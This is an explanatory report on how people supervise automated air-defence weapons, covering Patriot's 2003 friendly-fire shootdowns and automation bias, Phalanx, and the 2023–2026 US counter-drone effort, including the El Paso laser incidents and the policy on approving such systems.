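The hardest problem is deciding what the gun should do when it loses its link to the operator. If it stops firing, it cannot shoot anyone by mistake, but an attacker can disarm it by cutting the link. A gun that kept firing by itself would be unsupervised when soldiers and fleeing civilians were most likely to be in front of it. For a gun that shoots at people, stopping is the better choice, provided that guards are close enough to take over.

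## Patriot and land-based Phalanx: defences that can fire automatically

If a border gun loses contact with its operator, it can stop firing because nearby guards can take over. Guards cannot stop a ballistic missile or a rocket, so some air defences have a mode in which they fire unless a person prevents it. US forces protect bases with two such systems, Patriot and the land-based Phalanx. Patriot fires guided missiles at ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and aircraft, while Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Much more is publicly known about how people supervise Patriot than Phalanx, because Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

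### How Patriot chooses a target

A typical Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station, several launchers and support vehicles such as generators, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. The operators sit in the control station, which is a van.

The radar scans the sky, and a computer turns the echoes into tracks and classifies each object, mainly by how it flies. For example, a ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast, while an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, heads straight for the battery. The software can also predict where a missile will land, according to MIT Technology Review. Operators see the results as icons on a screen.

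The battery also sends aircraft a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically with the right code. This system is called identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply is only weak evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or switched off.

The software then ranks the threats, mainly by what they endanger and how little time remains to stop them. Suppose the radar is tracking three missiles. One will fall in empty desert, one will reach a port in 90 seconds, and one will reach an airfield in 60 seconds. The battery can ignore the first, and should engage the missile heading for the airfield before the one heading for the port. In 2003, Patriot crews let six Iraqi missiles fall because of where they were predicted to land, a US Central Command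 spokeswoman told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, so the human is on the loop. In either mode, the operator can abort the interceptor in flight. This description comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

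A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard needed only a person's permission to start, and the computer then ran most of the battle. That made sense in a nuclear war, at heights where no friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works lower, in crowded skies where tracks are easier to confuse.

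When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came in too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. After the war, the Army had great confidence in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports that the system had nearly fired on friendly aircraft.

Hawley's main criticism of the design is that the automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence the computer's decisions. A more graduated system might fire automatically at an object falling from 30 kilometres up, but require an operator's approval to fire at one descending from five kilometres near a friendly airfield.

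### The land-based Phalanx

The US Navy built Phalanx as a ship's last defence against missiles. The Army mounted it on a trailer and sent it to Iraq in 2005 to protect bases from rockets and mortars. It is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun that can fire 4,500 rounds a minute. Other radars around the base usually detect the launch first and pass the track to a command post, which sounds the warning sirens. The gun's own radar then follows the incoming round and the outgoing bullets, and its computer corrects the aim by the distance between them.

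Classification is easier for Phalanx than for Patriot because an unguided rocket or mortar shell follows an arc that no pilot would fly. The computer extends the arc to the ground and compares the predicted impact point with protected zones, which staff draw around places such as sleeping quarters and fuel tanks. A round that will land outside these zones needs no response. Staff can also block the gun from firing in certain directions, such as towards a control tower.

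Like Patriot, Phalanx can either recommend firing and wait for an operator to press a button, or open fire by itself. In automatic mode, the operator's main safeguard is the hold-fire control, which stops the gun from firing while its radar continues to track. A crew can hold fire while a helicopter crosses the base, then release the hold. They need to release it carefully, because the gun may fire a burst if a track already meets the firing conditions.

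Even a justified burst carries some risk, because most of the rounds miss and can fall to the ground. The land-based gun therefore uses rounds that self-destruct in the air. A three-second burst contains 225 rounds, so if one fuse in 50 failed, four or five live rounds would land on or around the base.

### How many seconds a person has

A simple sum shows why a commander might choose the automatic mode:

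time to decide = distance / speed − time to establish a track − time needed for firing

If radar first detects a rocket 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the rocket will arrive in 20 seconds. If tracking takes 5 seconds and the gun must start firing 5 seconds before impact, the operator has 10 seconds to decide. Five seconds before impact, the rocket is 1.5 kilometres away, which is about the gun's effective range.

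| Threat | First seen at | Speed | Time to arrival | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 6 km | 300 m/s | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Rocket seen late | 4.5 km | 300 m/s | 15 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Slow drone | 3 km | 30 m/s | 100 seconds | 90 seconds |

Ten seconds is enough for a trained operator who is already looking at the screen to fire at one rocket. If noticing the track, checking for friendly aircraft and pressing the button take 8 seconds, the operator has 2 seconds to spare. But if a second rocket follows 2 seconds behind the first, the operator finishes with it 4 seconds too late. The drone leaves time to look through a camera and telephone somebody, so there is much less reason to let a machine fire at it automatically, unless many drones arrive together.

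An operator has no more time to veto a shot than to approve one. If time runs out, a system that needs approval (a human in the loop) doesn't fire and the rocket lands on the base, while a system that fires unless vetoed (a human on the loop) shoots, perhaps at a friendly helicopter. Automatic fire is therefore easiest to justify where the target's path is unmistakable and the airspace is empty, and neither was true for Patriot in 2003.

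### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft, the second of a pair, was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

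The battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. The software's criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and a jet descending towards its base near the battery met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

Identification signals should have prevented the error. The battery's equipment for the encrypted code, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. Ground staff had checked the aircraft's transponder before the engines started, so the transponder probably failed after that. The inquiry considered a power failure the most likely cause, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The coalition also used a simpler, unencrypted system called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded its codes. Loading them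 might not have saved the aircraft, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

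According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at under 10 seconds. The ministry's figure is probably more reliable, because it comes from an inquiry into this event with access to witness statements, while Hawley mentions his in passing. He may also have counted from a later point in the engagement.

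The US investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the existing rules, and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

In the British account, the crew considered the target and launched the missile. People therefore made the decision to fire, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the software they were supposed to be checking.

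### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a US Air Force F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted his aircraft. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, according to a press account reprinted by the AI Incident Database. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. The pilot's equipment had correctly detected a radar, but he misidentified it.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode and could still select a target, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

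In early April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare for an engagement and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

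The standby setting had stopped the launchers from firing, but the automated rule for deciding when to fire was still running. The order to make the launchers ready removed the only remaining barrier, so it had the effect of an order to fire.

Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In 2007, Hawley also described the jet as misclassified. Ten years later he wrote that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track, and that the interceptor's seeker had searched for a missile and found the F/A-18 instead. A television reporter with a Patriot battery during the war also described crews sometimes seeing incoming missiles that did not exist.

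The official finding deserves more weight, but the difference matters for preventing another accident. A better transponder could save a jet that the software has misclassified, but it would not help with a false track, because no aircraft is there to reply and the lack of a reply would seem to confirm that the track was hostile.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and that the board judged the officer with hindsight.

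### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Secretary of Defense, examined all three incidents. It found that the Mode 4 identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that air defence units did not share information well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone", and that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the war.

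Patriot's assigned job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. A crew could therefore shoot down a friendly jet only if the system took it for a missile. This happened very rarely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two, or one for every 20,500 sorties. But US crews engaged only nine real missiles, so:

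2 / (9 + 2) = 18%

Nearly one in five engagements was against a friendly aircraft. With nine real missiles to engage, the system could have shot down no more than about one friendly aircraft per 450,000 sorties if that share was to stay below 1%.

The Patriot crews had learned to trust the label on the screen, and a crew that trusts a wrong label can kill a friendly pilot within a minute. Guards at the Y-12 nuclear plant faced similarly lopsided odds but learned to dismiss alarms, so they may miss an intruder.

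The Defense Science Board thought automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks. But because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, the board wanted operators to have more control. It also recommended protections that don't depend on the crew's judgement, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British inquiry similarly noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

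### Why supervising automation is hard

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how operators could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn interviewing staff, observing training and reading the accident reports.

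Hawley argues that automation turns the operator into a supervisor, a job that people do badly. Someone who aims and fires a weapon by hand knows what it is doing at every moment, but a supervisor mostly watches a screen where nothing unusual happens, and few people can concentrate on that for hours. When something does go wrong, the supervisor has to work out what is happening before intervening, and there may not be time for that during a missile engagement.

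Experience can make this worse, because every uneventful shift gives the crew another reason to trust the machine while their own skills weaken from lack of use. They still have to take over in the unusual cases that the software handles worst. Simulators help only partly, because it is hard to rehearse situations nobody has foreseen.

Hawley thinks an automated weapon often needs more skilled operators, though many people assume the opposite, because operators must understand how the software reaches its conclusions to know when to doubt them. After 1991, the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its Patriot crews. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had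 weakened.

According to Hawley, earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training did not cover this. Instructors drilled crews in fixed routines, and units judged crews by how well they performed them. An operator who has never seen the software make a mistake has little reason to look for one. Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with someone at the console.

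Hawley's team identified automation bias as a major cause of the 2003 shootings, and Vane complained of "absolute trust in automation". There is good evidence that the operators trusted the system too much, but it is harder to say how much of that trust came from their own bias. The Army had taught them to trust the system, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing else to check it against. Two accidents cannot show what a more sceptical crew would have done with the same screen. Hawley mostly blames earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders.

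The British and American teams shared information, and the Defense Science Board heard from Army and Air Force investigators, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate inquiries would be. Hawley has a personal stake, because he had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper. But he wrote that warning before the accidents, which counts in his favour.

Mistaken shootdowns also happen when people have more control. The crew of the Vincennes, the US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, were under stress and misread data that their system had displayed correctly. More recently, a US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s. The Navy's investigation found that rushed training and failed equipment contributed, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025).

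### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, made the first change after the F/A-18 shooting by barring the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask for permission. In Hawley's view, the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, and the coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. He wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held authority over any Patriot launch.

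The Army then revised Patriot's software and tried moving the firing decision from the two people in the van to a larger team, called a Fire Coordination Center, at battalion headquarters. The team would have a fuller picture of the airspace, but the Army had to find out whether the team could decide fast enough.

Hawley, whose team took part in a 2006 test, reports that crews completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. He gives no count, so we can't tell whether the rate had improved since the war. The Army's assessment found that the existing training standard didn't prepare operators well enough for the new software.

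By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong. It had added more checks on firing decisions, added cases like those of 2003 to training, and taught operators to question the computer's classification. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Hawley wrote that similar errors continued to appear in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

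### Lives saved and lives lost

Patriot also did its main job in 2003. The Defense Science Board found that crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, so this record doesn't show how Patriot would perform against harder targets.

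Nobody can know how many people the nine missiles would otherwise have killed. One comparison is the Scud that hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991 and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery there had been running for about 100 hours, and a small error in its clock had grown until the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. It never fired. If each of the nine missiles in 2003 had a one-in-ten chance of doing as much harm, the expected toll would have been:

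9 × 0.1 × 28 = about 25 deaths

The one-in-ten chance is a guess, but the defence would be worth having even if the chance were much lower. US policy reflects the same need by not requiring senior review for some systems that defend manned bases against sudden or massed attacks.

Working transponders, narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles and safer routes could have prevented the three airmen's deaths without slowing the response to a ballistic missile. Hawley supports automatic fire against a mass missile attack, when operators who insist on checking everything could be overwhelmed. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely.

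One possible compromise is to let Patriot fire automatically at ballistic missiles but require approval for everything else. This might help in a case like the Tornado's, if the crew had time and other information. But any rule that varies by target type depends on the software classifying targets correctly, so this one would not have saved the F/A-18, which the system had labelled a ballistic missile.

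Automatic fire also cannot stop threats that the sensors miss. On 1 March 2026, a drone that radar had not detected killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

The next morning, local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

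As in 2003, friendly jets and enemy missiles were in the same sky, but this does not show that an automatic mode was responsible. US Central Command did not say whether the weapons were fired from the ground or from another aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible. If they are right, a pilot decided to fire and no missile battery was involved. Central Command declined to comment on that claim because the investigation was still open.

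The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, whose tally extends to September 2026, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire. Officials do not appear to have published any finding that automated fire control contributed to the losses.

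## Defending US bases against drones, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, small drones flew repeatedly over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia. TWZ's *Drones Over U.S. Bases May Be Threatening Spy Flights* cites Langley as an example of the incursions that senators later asked a general to explain. The Air Force does not appear to have published a count of the flights or said who was responsible.

Unlike the rockets and missiles that Phalanx and Patriot stop, most small drones fly slowly enough to give an operator a minute or more to decide, but the operator often cannot tell an attacker's drone from a hobbyist's. A weapon aimed at a drone over the United States can also endanger an airliner.

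### Counting the incursions

General Gregory Guillot, head of US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, told senators that the military recorded 350 drone detections at 100 installations in 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *NORAD commander says hundreds of drone incursions were detected*. This is the clearest official figure, but it depends partly on how good each base's sensors are. A base that buys better radar can record more detections even if no more drones fly over it.

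Figures from the Mexican border are much higher. Military officials have spoken of more than 1,000 incursions a month there, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). Guillot wrote in *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot, United States Air Force* (2026) that troops on the border had stopped more than 100 small drones in the past year. At the hearing, he said 93 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Northern Command*, 2026). Both numbers are below 1% of 12,000 incursions a year, but they cover only drones that tracked or threatened the troops.

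Guillot also told senators that the military can defeat about a quarter of the drones it detects, according to the military news site SOFX. "Defeat" can include cutting a drone's radio link, after which the drone may just fly home and its owner can send it back the next night.

In the first hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a Northern Command team detected and stopped small drones over what Guillot called a "strategic" installation in the United States. The command would not name the base, but the military sometimes uses "strategic" for sites linked to nuclear weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. Northern Command says it thwarted a drone threat* (2026). A spokesperson later said there had been several incursions and the team had responded by jamming, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military reveals more details about drone incursions at strategic base* (2026).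 The command had not found any hostile intent and would not say whether anyone had recovered a drone.

In March, Barksdale Air Force Base, a B-52 base in Louisiana, told people to take shelter after a drone sighting. SOFX cites a confidential briefing, obtained by ABC News, that describes waves of 12 to 15 drones over the base that resisted jamming and did not transmit like commercial models. It is unclear whether these flights were connected to those at the unnamed base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drones Incursions Over B-52 Base Spark Concern*. If the briefing is accurate, a method that worked at one base could fail at another.

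### How a counter-drone system works

A counter-drone system combines several kinds of sensor because each kind misses some drones. Radar works at night and measures distance, but a small plastic drone returns an echo about as strong as a large bird's. Software therefore looks for the flicker that spinning rotors add to the echo. Radio receivers pick up the link between a drone and its pilot, and can sometimes locate the pilot, but a drone on a pre-programmed route may transmit nothing. Cameras show what an object looks like, but they have a narrow view at long range, so they usually have to be aimed using data from another sensor.

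Fusion software merges these detections into one track. If the radar and the radio receiver both detect something in the same direction, and the camera shows four rotors there, the object is almost certainly a drone.

The system must then identify whose drone it is, which is harder. Software can compare the track with a list of friendly flights and check for an identification signal. But a friendly drone that nobody has put on the list looks like an intruder, however good the sensors are.

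Militaries have five main ways to stop a drone.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Danger to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out control or navigation signals | Has little effect on a drone that needs neither | Interference with aircraft radios and navigation |
| Interceptor drone | Rams or nets the target | Usually stops one target per flight | Both drones may fall |
| Gun | Hits the drone with bullets or fragments | Short range against a small target | Stray rounds come down somewhere |
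| Laser | Heats one spot until a part fails | Handles one target at a time and works poorly in fog or dust | The beam continues past the target |
| Microwave weapon | Overloads the drone's electronics | Short range | Other electronics in the beam may fail |

Jamming works if the jammer's signal is strong enough at the drone to drown out the pilot's. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so for two transmitters of equal power:

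jammer's advantage = (pilot's distance from drone / jammer's distance from drone)²

If the pilot is 2 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal is 16 times as strong as the pilot's. Satellite navigation signals are far weaker because they come from orbit, so a jammer can block them over a much larger area, and passing aircraft can lose them too.

A group of drones is a problem for any weapon that handles one target at a time. If a laser needs 5 seconds to destroy a drone and 2 seconds to turn to the next, it would take about 105 seconds to deal with 15 drones. The last drone, flying at 20 metres a second, would cover 2.1 kilometres in that time. Jammers and microwave weapons can affect several drones at once, which is one reason to have more than one method. Guillot told senators that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for many ways to stop drones.

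### Who approves the shot

Northern Command's team at the unnamed base used a "flyaway kit", a set of sensors and weapons that the military can send to bases without their own. Guillot wrote in March 2026 that the command had one kit and expected more in late spring. According to Military Times (2026), the arms maker Anduril supplies the kit, and 11 soldiers operate it.

The kit automates most of the early steps. A trailer with a radar and a thermal camera finds targets by itself, and a radio device called Pulsar detects, classifies and jams drones' signals. The kit's interceptor drone, Anvil, can track and disable a target without a pilot, but according to a Pentagon photo caption it does so when an operator prompts it, so a human makes the decision to use it. It is less clear who controls jamming. Northern Command said that the kit "engaged its jamming protocol", which does not show whether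 a soldier approved each use.

An operator fires the Army's counter-drone laser, but an automatic safety system can block the shot. Colonel Scott McLellan, a deputy director of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, told DefenseScoop that several conditions must be met before the laser can fire. By contrast, some air-defence guns fire unless their crew intervenes.

### The law and the risks at home

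Each of these weapons can hurt bystanders. A 2-kilogram drone that loses power 100 metres up could hit the ground at up to about 160 kilometres an hour. Jamming can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners. Senator Jack Reed said that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees the safety of US airspace, had warned that lasers could kill or permanently injure people in civilian aircraft.

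Destroying a drone in the United States can also be a crime, because federal law treats drones as aircraft. The Pentagon has an exception for certain facilities under 10 U.S.C. 130i. Guillot told senators in early 2025 that only about half of US bases qualified. Commanders also had to wait until a drone was over the base, although it could film the base from outside the fence. Guillot asked Congress to cover every base and some of the area around each one. Senator Tom Cotton said the existing arrangement "sounds crazy", since commanders could use force against terrorists who drove a truck through the gate.

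The limits exist because the airspace outside the fence is public. Section 130i requires the Pentagon and the FAA to carry out a "risk-based assessment" of the effect on air traffic before the military uses these powers. The military must also formally notify the FAA when it takes any counter-drone action in US airspace, according to Fortune (2026). Judging by the two agencies' arguments, the law does not clearly settle whether the FAA can refuse.

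### The laser incidents near El Paso

On 9 February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection staff near El Paso, Texas, used a laser on loan from the Pentagon to shoot down an object. DefenseScoop reports that the object was Mylar balloons, the shiny kind sold for parties.

Late the next evening the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso to civilian flights, planning to keep it closed for ten days, but reopened it within eight hours. Airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and some medical evacuation flights had to take other routes, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The FAA also closed a large area of southern New Mexico for three days without explaining why.

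The Trump administration first said that drones belonging to Mexican drug cartels had entered US airspace. Unnamed government and airline officials told reporters that the FAA had closed the airspace because of the laser, according to DW. They said that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser on 20 February, but that the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval. Later evidence supports the officials' account. Senator Maria Cantwell (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that at a classified briefing on 4 March, the leaders of the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the FAA acknowledged serious failures between their agencies.

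On 25 February soldiers used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles south-east of El Paso. The drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, which had launched it without telling the military task force on the border. Reuters gives the date in *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico* (Shepardson, 2026). The FAA closed the airspace around Fort Hancock the next day, and the restriction lasted until June.

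The public still doesn't know who authorised either shot, because the administration has said the incidents are classified. In the dispute over the laser's first use, the FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied the data it needed for a safety assessment, according to a letter from Senator Duckworth's office (2026). Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, told the Senate that the laser's use followed 14 months of coordination and that section 130i did not require the FAA's approval. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said in a closed briefing that the El Paso operation "was not well coordinated".

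Ditlevson may be right about approval, but the operation could still have been unlawful. If the law requires an assessment and the agencies never finished one, the Pentagon would have violated that requirement even if it did not need approval. Cantwell thought the operation probably broke the law. A separate counter-drone law covers the Department of Homeland Security and may have applied because the department's staff fired the laser. That law also requires coordination with the FAA.

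Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the closure was not a mistake and that he did not think poor communication had caused the problems, according to OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). Closing the airspace was a reasonable response to a laser that the FAA had not assessed, but the need to close it suddenly shows that coordination had already failed.

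The two shots went wrong for different reasons. Near El Paso, the operators mistook a balloon for a drone. A Mylar balloon reflects radar well and has no radio link, so it can look much like a drone on a pre-programmed route, although a clear camera image should show the difference. Near Fort Hancock, the target was a drone, and better sensors might only have made the soldiers more confident. They needed to know that the drone was friendly, and Customs and Border Protection could have told them by phone. People decided to fire in both cases, so having a human in the loop did not prevent either mistake.

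Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate jointly. They do not appear to have published any findings.

### Testing the laser

On 7 and 8 March the FAA and other agencies tested the Army's laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Officials told DefenseScoop that testers fired the laser at the fuselage of an old Boeing 767 for several seconds at the laser's maximum effective range without damaging the fuselage. The testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that the safety system would stop the laser from firing. At one point the laser shut itself off unexpectedly because it had picked up the signal of an airliner approaching Albuquerque, miles away.

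That unplanned shutdown is good evidence that the system errs towards caution. It also suggests the laser might often be unavailable near a busy airport such as El Paso's. The safety system relies at least partly on signals from aircraft, so it might not protect a balloon, which sends none, or an aircraft whose transponder has failed, like the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. McLellan said the tests included unknown aircraft, but officials have not explained how the laser recognised them.

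On 10 April the FAA (2026) and the Pentagon announced a safety agreement for the laser. The FAA had concluded that the laser, with its controls in place, did not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft. According to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026), the agreement allows the military to use counter-drone equipment under conditions approved in advance, which should reduce the need for emergency closures. Neither agency would release the agreement when DefenseScoop asked for it.

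Two days of tests can show that a safety system works, but not that it almost never fails. If testers try it n times without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) is about:

3 / n

A hundred successful trials would therefore still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 by trials alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row. Engineers can also analyse the design for possible faults, as the Department of Energy requires for remote guns, but the public cannot judge that analysis without seeing it.

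### The memorandum and its corrected copy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September to speed up approvals. It gives a central role to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to coordinate its counter-drone work and purchases. The task force had committed more than $600 million to new equipment by April 2026, according to Joint Base San Antonio.

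According to the Pentagon's announcement of the memorandum, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, officials who approve counter-drone equipment must treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who denies a request must send the task force a written explanation. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The memorandum also aims to shorten computer-security approvals for tested systems from months to days or weeks. It allows temporary or conditional approvals where tests show that the risk is low or manageable.

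Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), the corrected copy tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. A footnote explains that the correction removes references to a deputy general counsel for a related weapons office. Finished legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The correction does not appear to relax the deadlines.

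Reusing safety reviews makes sense for hazards that come with the equipment, such as a battery that can catch fire. It is riskier for hazards that depend on the place. Suppose that an aircraft is behind the target in 1 of every 1,000 laser shots over empty desert, and in 1 of every 50 near an airport. If the safety system fails 3% of the time and troops fire 100 shots a year, the expected number of times a year that the beam crosses an aircraft's path is:

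desert: 100 × 1/1,000 × 0.03 = 0.003

airport: 100 × 1/50 × 0.03 = 0.06

The numbers are invented to illustrate how the same laser could be 20 times as dangerous in a different place. It therefore matters a great deal whether officials treat a move to busier airspace as a material change.

The reporting rule may also make it safer for an official with doubts to approve a request than to delay it. A delay creates a record that goes to the task force, while the Pentagon's announcement describes no similar record for an approval that turns out badly. But unexplained delays also do harm, and before the memorandum nobody may have been tracking that harm.

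Neither version would necessarily have prevented the El Paso dispute, because the memorandum does not change the procedures under section 130i, and the missing assessment was between the Pentagon and the FAA.

### The November agreement on civilian safety

On 9 November the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement that addresses this gap more directly. They will coordinate technical requirements, field tests and data sharing with the FAA, according to MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*. The FAA will quickly assess the safety of proposed systems and recommend ways to reduce the risks.

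DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) notes that the departments did not publish the text of their agreement. Their announcement says that the FAA can take its own protective measures, including restricting airspace, if it thinks a system needs more safeguards. It does not say that the FAA can stop another department from using a weapon. If the agencies disagree, the FAA may therefore have to close the airspace, as it did at El Paso.

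Agencies may now agree more often. An FAA official told Reuters that the agency had approved more than 1,000 requests to coordinate counter-drone measures with the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to UA.News' *US accelerates deployment of counter-drone systems*. In October the FAA also banned unauthorised drone flights below 400 feet in a strip one nautical mile wide along the whole Mexican border. The ban makes it easier to recognise an intruding drone, as long as agencies tell each other about their own flights.

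### Speed or more review

Supporters of faster approval can point to attacks abroad and an alleged plot in the United States. In 2025 Ukraine hid dozens of attack drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and badly damaged military sites. In March 2026 a drone that radar missed killed six US soldiers in Kuwait. Later that month, according to Task & Purpose, an Iranian-backed militia attacked an American air base in Iraq with small drones. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the FBI had arrested five men over an alleged plan to use explosive drones at and near a White House event. Drone makers can also change their designs within weeks, so equipment that waits months for approval may be out of date when it arrives.

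The main argument for review is that a mistake could kill many people. An airliner can carry more than a hundred, and a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington killed 67 in 2025. Investigators found that the Army and the FAA had not shared safety data about earlier close calls. The public evidence from the United States is also less alarming than the evidence from abroad. Guillot said in early 2025 that his main concern about flights over bases was surveillance, and Northern Command had found no hostile intent behind the incursions at the strategic base.

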